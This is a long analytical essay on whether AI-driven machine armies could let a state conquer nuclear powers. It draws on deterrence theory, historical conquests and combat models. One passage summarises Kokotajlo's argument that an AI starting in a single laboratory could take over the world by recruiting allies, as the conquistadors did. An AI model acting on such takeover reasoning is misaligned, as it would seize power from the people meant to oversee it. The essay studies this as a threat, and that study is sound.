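The percentages mean little because Schram picked the inputs to draw a graph. More importantly, he built the model for disputes in which neither side's existence is at stake, so the defender can never choose to launch its missiles to avoid losing. The model therefore fits a fight over a border province or an ally much better than the conquest of a nuclear state. Schram also leaves open whether rapid decision-making would make escalation more likely. The shortest wars might be among the most dangerous, because a machine attack that destroyed an army in an hour would give the victim's leaders very little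 time to work out whether their nuclear forces were next.

### What conventional superiority has won from nuclear rivals

Bowen, who teaches at the US Naval War College, looked for cases in which one nuclear power tried to coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. He found thirteen such demands, five of which worked. By his reading, the challenger met two conditions in all five. It could win while limiting the territory, targets, size and duration of the fighting, and its own nuclear arsenal was strong enough to make escalation a terrible choice for the other side.

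Two crises between India and Pakistan show how much the first condition matters. In early 1999 Pakistani troops slipped 8 to 12 kilometres into Indian-held Kashmir and occupied mountain posts above an important supply road. India's government ordered its forces not to cross the line that divides Kashmir. They retook the heights one by one, and on the day they captured a peak called Tiger Hill, Pakistan announced that it would withdraw.

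After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India mobilised more than 500,000 troops for eight months and demanded, among other things, that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men. Pakistan did not hand them over. India had much the same nuclear advantage as before, but this time it had no option for a quick, limited attack. Seizing even small pieces of Pakistani territory would have taken at least four to six weeks.

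A machine army might have given India capabilities it lacked in 2002. Indian analysts complained that the armed forces did not have a single helicopter that could fly low over rough ground on a dark night, and Pakistan had lined the border with bunkers and minefields. Good autonomous drones could plausibly deal with both problems. If so, AI would make Bowen's first condition easier to satisfy, and limited coercion of nuclear powers might work more often than it has.

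These findings may not apply to conquest, because none of the thirteen demands required a nuclear power to give up its government or any undisputed part of its homeland. India's success in 1999, for example, was recovering hills on its own side of the line. The sample is also small, and Bowen already knew how each crisis ended when he made his own judgment of whether the challenger had had a workable limited option.

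Countries that might be invaded also adapt. Pakistan's nuclear posture is to disperse its weapons early in a crisis and let lower-level commanders use them, which makes it much harder for an invader to keep a war limited. Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, observe that many countries rely on nuclear weapons to compensate for weak conventional forces. A country facing an unbeatable army would have strong reason to do the same. North Korea has gone further, at least in words. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that in 2022 it declared it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

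### Nuclear states, their allies and everyone else

Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence poses a dilemma for anyone who hopes to win the AI race. If deterrence holds, the winner will not rule the world, but if it fails, everyone is in danger whoever wins, partly because countries will take desperate steps to save their deterrents. For instance, a government might give more people the authority to launch, or threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

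The first half of the dilemma is less reassuring than it sounds, because the winner could still fight proxy wars, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to start more of them. A country that could beat any army might come to dominate many of the 184 UN members that have no nuclear weapons, which would fall short of ruling the world but would still be a larger empire than any in history.

They also suggest that these extra wars might not greatly increase the risk of an all-out nuclear war. This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's argument. If nuclear powers back opposite sides in each war, every war is another chance for an accident or a misreading, even if no single war is very dangerous.

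A country's protection would depend on whose nuclear weapons, if any, defend it. A state with its own surviving arsenal is in the strongest position. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, expects nuclear weapons to deter direct challenges to such a state's core interests even if the challenger has AGI.

Allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons are much more exposed. This arrangement, called extended deterrence, depends on the protector being willing to risk its own cities for someone else's. Khrushchev doubted that the Americans would do this for West Berlin, where Soviet forces had overwhelming local superiority. In April 1961, he said of Western leaders who would start such a war, "There are no such idiots or they have not yet been born." But President John F. Kennedy privately wrote to his commander in the city that "we shall have to use nuclear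 weapons in the end" if all else failed. After Kennedy publicly repeated his commitment to the city, Khrushchev told his allies that war was possible. He dropped his ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

Extended deterrence can work against a stronger army. But in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles, and Bowen thinks American nuclear superiority made the threat believable. A protector facing an AI-equipped power with a large, secure arsenal would not have that advantage.

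A further weakness, in Schram's model, is that nuclear risk deters the protector as well as the attacker. With the values he uses for his graph, a protector would need at least an even chance of winning the conventional war before it would fight. Without the nuclear risk, it would fight with a one-in-ten chance. Against an army that nobody can beat, it would not have even that. American officials had a similar worry about far weaker opponents. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, quotes Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official under President Bill Clinton, who feared that aggressors might think a threat to American cities could make the United States abandon its commitments.

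The traditional remedy is a tripwire. The protector stations some of its own soldiers in the allied country, too few to stop an invasion but enough that an attacker would have to kill them, which would make it very hard for the protector to stay out. Autonomous weapons could weaken this arrangement. An invader with precise enough machines might surround the garrison without harming it. And if the protector replaced its soldiers with drones to save lives, an attack on the garrison would kill none of its troops, so the protector could stay out more easily.

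Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector would have to rely on making conquest fail or making the attacker's losses too high. Whether they could do this against a machine army does not depend on nuclear deterrence.

### What North Korea and Russia can show

Winter-Levy's evidence that strength gives little leverage over nuclear states is mostly economic. Winter-Levy cites the thousandfold lead of the United States and South Korea over North Korea, and the smaller American lead over Russia. This is quite strong evidence about pressure. But sanctions work only if the target decides to comply, and North Korea's leaders can refuse for as long as they can bear the hardship. An occupying army can take over the ministries, the ports and perhaps the missile bases without their agreement.

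The comparison is stronger if it includes military power. Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States is far stronger than Russia in conventional forces too. The United States and South Korea could very probably defeat North Korea's army as well, and they have not tried, but nuclear weapons are only one of the reasons. North Korean artillery can hit Seoul, China might intervene as it did in 1950, and the winners would have to run a ruined country of 26 million people. Nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006, so something besides nuclear weapons must have protected it in those years.

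A good enough machine army might remove several of the other reasons not to invade the North. It might disable North Korean artillery before the guns did much damage, and police the country without putting foreign soldiers at risk. The nuclear threat would then have to deter an invasion more or less alone, which it has never clearly had to do in Korea.

There are still reasons to think a nuclear threat would stop an invasion. An invasion would threaten the regime's survival, which sanctions mostly have not done. Leaders who accepted decades of isolation to build a bomb are unlikely to be bluffing, and an attacker would have to be almost certain that they were. But this argument depends on what the regime stands to lose, and it would be just as strong if the two economies were the same size. The thousandfold ratio shows that rich countries can't easily coerce North Korea, but it provides very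 little evidence about whether someone could conquer it.

### Conquest in small steps

An attacker could try never to take enough at once to justify a nuclear war. Schelling described how a state "can begin his intrusion on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then increase it gradually. Strategists call this salami tactics, and each slice is a fait accompli, a change made before the other side can prevent it. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) uses a game-theoretic model to find when the method is most attractive. These are situations where retaliating would be burdensome, the change is hard to reverse, each step demands little of the attacker, and the attacker expects to make further grabs but the victim doesn't expect them.

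Machines would help with several of these. A drone force that arrived overnight and dug in would be hard to remove without a battle. If it met resistance, its owner could blame a software fault and withdraw it, much as states now blame lost patrols or private citizens.

States have often gained territory by fait accompli. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 successful cases between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), and Maass cites his finding that states gain land this way about nine times as often as by threats. In a recent case, Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, and suffered one casualty by the count in the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

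Suppose the attacker divides the gain of 10 in the earlier arithmetic into ten slices worth 1 each. It can accept a risk of about 0.1 per cent for each slice, or about 1 per cent in total, the same as for a single invasion. Slicing therefore helps only if taking a tenth of the country creates less than a tenth of the danger of a full invasion. That is very likely true of the first few slices, because no government is going to start a nuclear war over a fishing village. The attacker can also stop after any slice if the victim's reaction alarms it, whereas a full invasion is hard to call off halfway.

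The strongest argument that gradual conquest could work is that the victim may never reach a point when fighting back makes sense. Each time, it can accept another small loss or run some risk of annihilation, and accepting the loss looks wiser. Because the attacker has already moved, the victim has to take the step that might lead to nuclear war. If few people die and nobody can be quite sure who ordered what, even a resolute government might put off the decision until it had nothing left to defend.

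However, victims tolerate a small land grab largely because they think the attacker might stop there. A state known to have an unbeatable army that had already taken three provinces could hardly persuade anyone that it didn't want a fourth. Most past land grabs had a natural stopping point. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of those since 1918 were in grey areas, such as islands between two countries or stretches of unclear border. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his latest book, adds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued. Russia took Crimea from a country with no nuclear weapons, and Ukraine fought back when Russia tried to take Kyiv in 2022.

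The sceptics have the better argument about the heartland of a nuclear state, where each further slice of territory brings the machines closer to the people who can order a launch. The attacker has the advantage near the state's borders and among its allies. A government can try to limit the damage by announcing exactly which step would mean nuclear war, but the attacker would then know how much it could take safely.

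## History: what large military leads have and have not achieved

Brinkmanship matters only if the attacker can win the conventional war. People who expect AI to make such a victory easy point to wars in which a technically advanced force destroyed a much bigger one. Doubters point mostly to wars in which the stronger side won nearly every battle but still failed to control the country. How well each case applies to a machine army depends on whether the loser had nuclear weapons, whether the winner wanted to rule the country or only to beat its army, and whether the lead lasted.

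### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, surrendered. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and about 200 men invaded the Inca empire, which had perhaps ten million people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, uses these conquests to answer the common objection that an AI starting out in one laboratory would need godlike technology to overpower the rest of the world. In his 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that the Spaniards' technology was only somewhat better than their enemies'. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, they fought mostly with swords, and many of them gave up steel armour for the Aztecs' cloth version. He sees conquest as mostly diplomacy. The invader beats one rival, recruits the losers and takes a bigger army to the next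 battle, so it never has to fight the whole empire at once.

The usual reply is that disease mostly explains the Spanish victories. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20 killed between five and eight million people in Mexico. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* credits disease with Pizarro's victory too, but its figures fit that explanation rather badly. They show the Inca population falling from about 10 million in 1532 to 8.3 million around 1550, and reaching one million only in 1791, so most of the decline came after the conquest.

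An earlier epidemic could still have mattered by killing Inca leaders. An Inca emperor and his heir died in the 1520s, probably of smallpox, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought over the throne. According to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, one of them, Atahualpa, won control on the day Pizarro landed.

The historian Matthew Restall puts more weight on local allies. In Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), he writes that Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the force besieging the city. Most of the others were the Aztecs' own subjects or old enemies. When the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards in June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home, and they returned only when the city was failing. In a passage from his book reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns,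 Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall attributes the Spanish victories to disease, native disunity and steel swords. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

Restall adds that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that up to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He didn't count them as failed conquests of empires, since the Aztecs and Incas had the only big empires. But the failures Restall counts include early attempts to conquer Yucatán, where the Spaniards fought the inhabitants and lost.

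Camilla Townsend, another historian, gives technology a much larger part in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or lost without allies, but argues that technology kept those allies loyal. The Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground. After the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed between 400 and 600 of them, Cortés fought for several weeks before losing another man. He burned villages until their people made peace. Ships kept bringing men, horses and gunpowder, and more towns joined him after these arrived. Her argument strengthens Kokotajlo's, because a modest lead in weapons can achieve a great deal if it convinces everyone else that the side with the lead will win.

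Kokotajlo's third conquistador, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no such help from disease, because the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. He captured a string of ports between 1506 and 1513, but he was also the only one of the three who did not overthrow a great empire. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that, before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful non-Western states.

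A state with far better AI might gain allies as Cortés did. Small countries would have a reason to join the side with the unbeatable army, and separatists inside the rival state might too. But the rival would know much more about its enemy than the Aztecs did. Townsend notes that Europeans were already exhibiting Aztec treasure in Brussels in July 1520, when the Aztecs did not know what to call the newcomers. A nuclear power might misjudge an enemy's drones, but it would know who was building them and would have years of warning.

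### Omdurman

By 1898 the gap in weapons was far wider. At Omdurman in Sudan, the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had driven out the Egyptians thirteen years earlier. Winston Churchill, who fought there as a young officer, lists Kitchener's force in *The River War* as 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian soldiers. They had 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim machine guns, including those on the gunboats. Between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked them across open ground.

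About 12,000 Mahdists died at the Battle of Omdurman, against 48 of Kitchener's men, a ratio of 250 to one. A teaching extract, *Winston Churchill's account of the Battle of Omdurman*, puts the Mahdist dead at 10,000, which is still more than 200 to one. Even so, Kitchener nearly lost a brigade. He set off for the city too early and left Hector MacDonald's 3,000 men exposed on the plain. Some 15,000 Mahdists attacked them from one direction and, as that attack weakened, a second force came down from the hills behind the brigade. Churchill thought MacDonald's position would have been almost hopeless if the two forces had arrived together.

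The aftermath is the best historical support for the conquest claim. The Mahdist ruler escaped, but a British-led force killed him in November 1899, losing only three men. Britain then governed Sudan, officially in partnership with Egypt, until 1956. Several revolts broke out in the first ten years, and the British quickly put down each one.

Kitchener's conquest of Sudan depended on more than machine guns. In 1883, Mahdist forces had wiped out an Egyptian army that also had a technological lead, being equipped with modern rifles and artillery. Kitchener added a railway, a river fleet and more than two years of preparation. Two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, and about 2,500 men from tribes that had suffered under the Mahdists fought beside them. After the conquest, the British ruled largely through Egyptian officials and, from the 1920s, through local sheikhs.

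The lead also lasted because the Mahdists had no way to buy equivalent weapons. Ethiopia, by contrast, imported large numbers of modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and destroyed an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Whether a country facing an AI-equipped invader would be in Ethiopia's position or the Mahdists' would depend on whether it could buy or steal a good enough model.

### The 1991 Gulf War

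Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* uses a more recent example, the 1991 war in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in. The coalition, which had roughly equal numbers, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to technology that was better but not "godlike", such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights, and expects a short lead in superintelligence to bring the same result.

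The 100-hour figure excludes the more than five weeks of bombing that preceded the ground war. But about half of the 292 died in accidents or from other causes unrelated to the enemy, so the total understates how one-sided the fighting was.

Analysts disagree about the cause. Many credit the coalition's technology, and others blame Iraq's poor training, leadership and morale. Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, rejects both explanations. Advanced equipment can't easily explain why US Marines in tanks designed around 1960 also took very few losses. Low morale is also hard to square with the defeat of some of Iraq's Republican Guard, who stood and fought but lost just as badly.

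Biddle's explanation is that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. He restated it in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as failing to dig in their tanks properly or to post lookouts, and these did them far more harm against the coalition's weapons than they would have against older ones. Biddle tested this with computer simulations of one tank battle. American losses rose steeply if the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also if the Americans lost their heat-sensing sights.

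If Biddle is right, Aschenbrenner can't simply convert years of technological lead into a ratio of losses, because the ratio depends on how badly the other side fights. A superintelligence could give the attacker skill as well as weapons, and would probably notice an enemy's mistakes faster than any general. But the defender would not need superintelligence to correct errors as elementary as Iraq's, since an ordinary AI adviser could tell a commander to post lookouts.

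The coalition also had a limited goal, which *The Gulf War 30 Years Later* (Lacquement, 2020) describes as punishing aggression and freeing Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. In 2003 the United States tried to replace his government, with better weapons than in 1991 and against a weaker army, and took Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 Americans died before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat, and more than 4,000 died in the occupation that followed. The two wars had the same opponents and much the same imbalance of weapons, so the difference in outcome comes mostly from the winner's goal.

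### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical case of one state holding a superweapon. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had lost more than 20 million people in the war and was working on a bomb of its own.

Several prominent people wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. In April 1948, Churchill told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should leave Berlin and eastern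 Germany or have their cities razed.

Few people knew how small the American nuclear arsenal was in the late 1940s. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, though later estimates are somewhat higher. The military stored the bombs in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

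The American war plan of December 1948, named Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, which was more bombs than the United States then had. The following May, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that such an attack might kill 2.7 million people, injure another four million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the bombing to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

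The Soviet Union had a deterrent of a kind even without nuclear weapons, because its army could overrun America's allies. President Harry Truman also had moral objections to using the bomb. He told his advisers in July 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon, because it would wipe out women, children and other unarmed people. Most Americans wanted their soldiers home, and forcing terms on the Soviet Union might have meant occupying it. Some officials also thought there was plenty of time. Groves had predicted the Soviets would need as long as twenty years to build a bomb.

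The American monopoly on atomic weapons also brought few diplomatic gains. Joseph Stalin's government rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and, in June 1948, blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these planes were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. It defeated the blockade by flying supplies into the city. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look weak.

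The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb, built with the help of spies. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought the Soviets would most likely get the bomb in 1953.

Someone who believes in AI superweapons can fairly object that the atomic bomb was a tool for destroying cities, and that the United States had very few of them. A drone army that could protect Western Europe and occupy Moscow would have removed several of Truman's reasons for restraint. This is also a single case, involving an elected government at the end of a terrible war, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the same four-year monopoly. The episode does show that a state can hold back from using a weapon nobody else has, even when it expects to lose the advantage and serious people urge it to strike, though a rival government would be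 unwise to rely on the same restraint again.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam at the peak of the war and complete air superiority over the south. It dropped more than twice the weight of bombs it had dropped in the Second World War. North Vietnam and its southern allies lost most of the large battles and suffered several times as many deaths as their opponents. About 58,000 Americans died. The last American combat troops left in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon two years later.

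North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its patrons, the Soviet Union and (from 1964) China, did. American leaders never invaded the North, partly because they feared that China would intervene as it had in Korea. China had no nuclear weapons when it entered the Korean War, so the deterrence was not purely nuclear.

In late 2001, a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers brought down Afghanistan's Taliban government in about two months. As in Mexico, a small foreign force fought alongside thousands of local allies. The Americans also had air power, including the first armed drones. The United States then spent almost twenty years trying to keep a friendly government in place, with about 100,000 troops there at the peak. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last Americans had left.

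Alex Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, says that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. He doubts that AGI would fix the problem and thinks AGI could make it worse, because nationalist resistance might harden if people believed that any message favourable to the invader was AGI propaganda.

Fighting with drones instead of soldiers would have helped with one cause of these failures. The deaths of American soldiers turned many voters against the war in Vietnam. But saving soldiers' lives would not have been enough. By the late 2010s, fewer than thirty American troops were dying in Afghanistan each year, and the United States still left.

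The better argument for machines is that drones would not have surrendered or gone home, as Afghan army units did in 2021. That army had done most of the fighting and suffered most of the government's losses before it fell apart. The United States also wanted to leave behind a government that could survive without it, whereas Britain in Sudan meant to stay and rule. An AI-equipped conqueror that intended to stay would never need to hand its work over to an unreliable local army. But it would have to control millions of hostile people indefinitely, and neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan gives reason to think that superior weapons make this easy.

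### Few cases, and no machine soldiers

| Case | Did the loser have nuclear weapons? | What the stronger side wanted | How long its lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | No | To rule | Long enough for about three centuries of rule |
| Sudan, 1898 | No | To rule | For decades; Britain left in 1956 |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | To free Kuwait | Beyond the war |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Not until August 1949 | To contain its rival | Four years as a monopoly |
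| Vietnam, 1965–73 | No, but its allies did | To preserve a friendly government | Throughout the war |
| Iraq, 2003 | No | To install a new government | Throughout the war |
| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | No | To install a new government | Throughout the war |

No conqueror in the table faced an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are relevant to the conquest claim but provide almost no evidence for the impunity claim. The evidence on conquest is mixed. The Spaniards and the British turned a military lead into lasting rule, but over peoples who were divided and, in the Americas, dying in huge numbers. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States kept its military lead throughout but still could not establish the government it wanted or could not keep it in power.

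Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of technology from everything else, and they were not chosen at random. People remember Cortés because he won and Vietnam because a superpower lost, but they forget the expeditions that starved. A fair test would list every war in which one side had a large technological lead, including the little-known ones, and count the results.

Some wars have ended quickly without a large military lead. Germany conquered France in six weeks in 1940, although the Allies had more tanks and some of theirs were better. Weisiger attributes the victory to a successful deception and an enormous risk, since the French and British could have cut off the German advance if they had understood it sooner. He argues that an AGI might find the best available gamble but would still be gambling.

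Every army in the table was made of people, which is the largest difference from a future machine war. Conquerors who ran short of their own soldiers had to recruit others, who could desert, change sides or ask for something in return. The Tlaxcalans, the Aztecs' old enemies, received special privileges for helping Cortés, and Sudan's sheikhs kept much of their authority. The owner of a machine army would not have to bargain with anyone, so it could attempt conquests that earlier powers could not have staffed. But those bargains gave past conquerors interpreters, tax collectors and informers, and gave some of the conquered a reason to want the new regime to survive. A ruler who relied only on machines would have to gather information by surveillance and frighten people into obeying.

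## Combat models: could autonomous forces defeat and hold a country?

A state that manufactures its soldiers can have an army as big as its factories allow, however small its population. Since the First World War, military analysts have used equations to estimate how much advantage a larger force has in battle. These equations cover only the fighting, so a separate estimate is needed of whether machines could rule a country afterwards. That estimate depends partly on evidence from past occupations and partly on practical limits such as batteries.

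### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who built cars and studied flight, worked out the best known of these models. Suppose that one side has *A* machines and the other has *B*. Each machine on side A destroys *a* enemy machines per hour, and each one on side B destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

Dividing one equation by the other gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*, and integrating both sides gives

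*aA*² − *bB*² = constant.

If this difference is positive at the start, it stays positive, so side B runs out of machines while side A still has some. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of each machine times the square of the number of machines. The number is squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

By this law, 100 machines that are nine times as effective as the enemy's are an even match for 300 ordinary ones, since 9 × 100² and 300² both equal 90,000. They lose to 400 ordinary machines, about 265 of which survive (the square root of 160,000 − 90,000). But if 300 ordinary machines arrive in three separate groups of 100, the better machines destroy each group in turn and have about 82 left. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains that the law generally favours concentrating a force until no more of it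 will fit.

The law assumes that every machine can see and hit every enemy machine, and that it switches targets as soon as it destroys one. It also assumes that neither side retreats, gets reinforcements or runs out of ammunition. In a narrow street where machines meet one at a time, the extra ones can't fight until those ahead of them are destroyed. Strength is then quality times number, rather than quality times number squared, and the 100 better machines would match 900.

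Drones that explode on their targets don't fit the law either, because they can't move on to a second target. If each has a one-in-five chance of destroying a tank, 1,000 drones destroy about 200 tanks and 2,000 destroy about 400. Large numbers can still help by saturating the defences. A defence that can shoot down 900 drones lets through 100 out of 1,000 but 1,100 out of 2,000, so doubling the swarm multiplies the number that get through by eleven.

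Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, tested the law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not follow it either. They found instead a consistent difference between attacking and defending, which Lanchester's equations leave out. These results weaken the case for using the law to predict what swarms of autonomous aircraft would do.

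### RAND's 950 drones

The most relevant study is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026). It considers how AI might shift four contests in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Burdette et al. call the result a framework and a preliminary assessment. They don't simulate a whole war or estimate anyone's chance of conquering a country.

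ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example that uses Lanchester's law to weigh quantity against quality. In it, 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as a drone, meet 950 cheaper drones. Multiplying lethality by the square of the numbers gives the fighters a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win.

The drones win narrowly. By the same equations, about 304 of the 950 drones survive, and 900 would only have managed a draw. ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time" because the equations leave out chance. In this battle the fighters destroy about two drones for each fighter lost, although ScienceBlog describes them as destroying nine aircraft for each one they lose. The equations give that nine-to-one ratio only while the two sides have equal numbers. If it applied throughout this battle, 300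 fighters could destroy 2,700 drones.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel it. The RAND team thinks nine to one is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. Someone who expects superintelligence to produce a century of progress in ten years would not accept that limit. But ten times the numbers can cancel even a hundredfold advantage in quality, if the law holds and the weaker side can afford a force that large.

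RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 drones cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so a side that won with 950 drones against 300 J-20s would have spent a third less than its opponent. Under the square law, an aircraft that costs 4.7 times as much as another is worth buying only if it is at least 22 times as effective, because 4.7² is about 22.

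This comparison is flawed because the J-20 has a pilot and the 300 fighters in the example do not. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. Those savings would make the expensive fighters cheaper too, so the price ratio between two robotic fleets could be well below 4.7. If it fell below three, the more expensive fighters would be the better purchase.

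Cheap autonomous aircraft may also become more expensive. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, revisits the long rise in fighter prices that led the aerospace executive Norman Augustine to joke that the whole American defence budget would one day buy a single aircraft. It finds that autonomous aircraft could be more affordable than crewed fighters, but warns that their costs may grow too. RAND likewise advises the Pentagon to resist adding expensive features to every robot.

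The study has mixed implications for a would-be conqueror. If AI makes the size of a force matter more, a state with excellent AI and few factories could lose to one with mediocre AI and many factories. But a state that led in both AI and factories would benefit from both advantages, and the square law would not help the country it attacked.

### Hiding, command and cyberattack

RAND's other three findings mostly favour the defender. AI will make armies better at finding things, because it can quickly combine reports from many sensors, but it can also help them hide. In the RAND study, either side could use the "fog of war machine" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. It would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and schedule troop movements for times when no satellite was overhead.

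The RAND team gives two reasons why better AI would not simply see through this. The first is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This reason is weak, because computers routinely find good enough answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, and an attacker doesn't need a perfect picture. The second reason is stronger: even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. If a real launcher and a decoy look identical to every available sensor, a more intelligent AI can help only by suggesting where to put a better sensor.

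According to the study, armies are likely to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. Local decisions would still be needed even if one AI system could direct the whole force, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, and vice versa. In a machine army, each drone or small group would therefore need enough intelligence on board to carry on when the enemy jammed its radio. The force that Amodei imagines has this structure.

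More surprisingly, the study finds that AI could shift the advantage in cyber conflict from attackers to defenders. Attackers have the advantage now because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI could find the flaws before anyone installs the software. Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the key findings includes RAND's qualification that attackers will always keep some ability to get in. AI tools that guard a network also become targets, since an attacker who took one over might gain access to everything.

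This may be right in the long term but do little to protect a country that is a year behind. Armies run software that is decades old, and repairing it takes time even when an AI can find every flaw quickly. A country in the lead could attack before the other side's defences had adapted to its improved weapons. Nobody has good measurements of how long this window of vulnerability would last. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) is based on a literature review, consultation with several of the literature's leading authors, and brainstorming about how AI's strengths and weaknesses might matter. It acknowledges that it probably missed some factors. Work of this kind can identify ways that AI might help attackers and defenders, but it can't show which will matter more.

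RAND also advises American planners to assume that they will face sophisticated opponents who adapt, and not to count on an unassailable lead in AI. That is sensible advice for a defence ministry, but it means that the study mostly excludes the case that Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry about, in which the opponent has nothing comparable.

### Weisiger's case against the perfect general

In his essay for Perry World House, Weisiger doubts that AGI would bring easy victories, even against an opponent without it. Part of his argument comes from game theory. In any very competitive setting, each side learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will often lose.

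Suppose an army can enter a country through either of two valleys, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, a general who picks one valley will run into the defenders half the time, however well he reasons. A drone that surveys both valleys would improve those odds, as would an army big enough to attack through both at once. So Weisiger is right about intelligence on its own, but the projected machine army would also have better sensors and much larger numbers.

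Weisiger's argument about prepared defences doesn't depend on guessing. Modern weapons are so destructive that concentrated troops invite attack, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might find the way through with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even those losses to be heavy. *Obstructive Warfare* goes further and predicts that AI-assisted surveillance will make movement so deadly that armies retreat to fixed positions and cities. Large cities are among the places where the square law applies least, because walls and cellars hide most of the defenders from most of the attackers.

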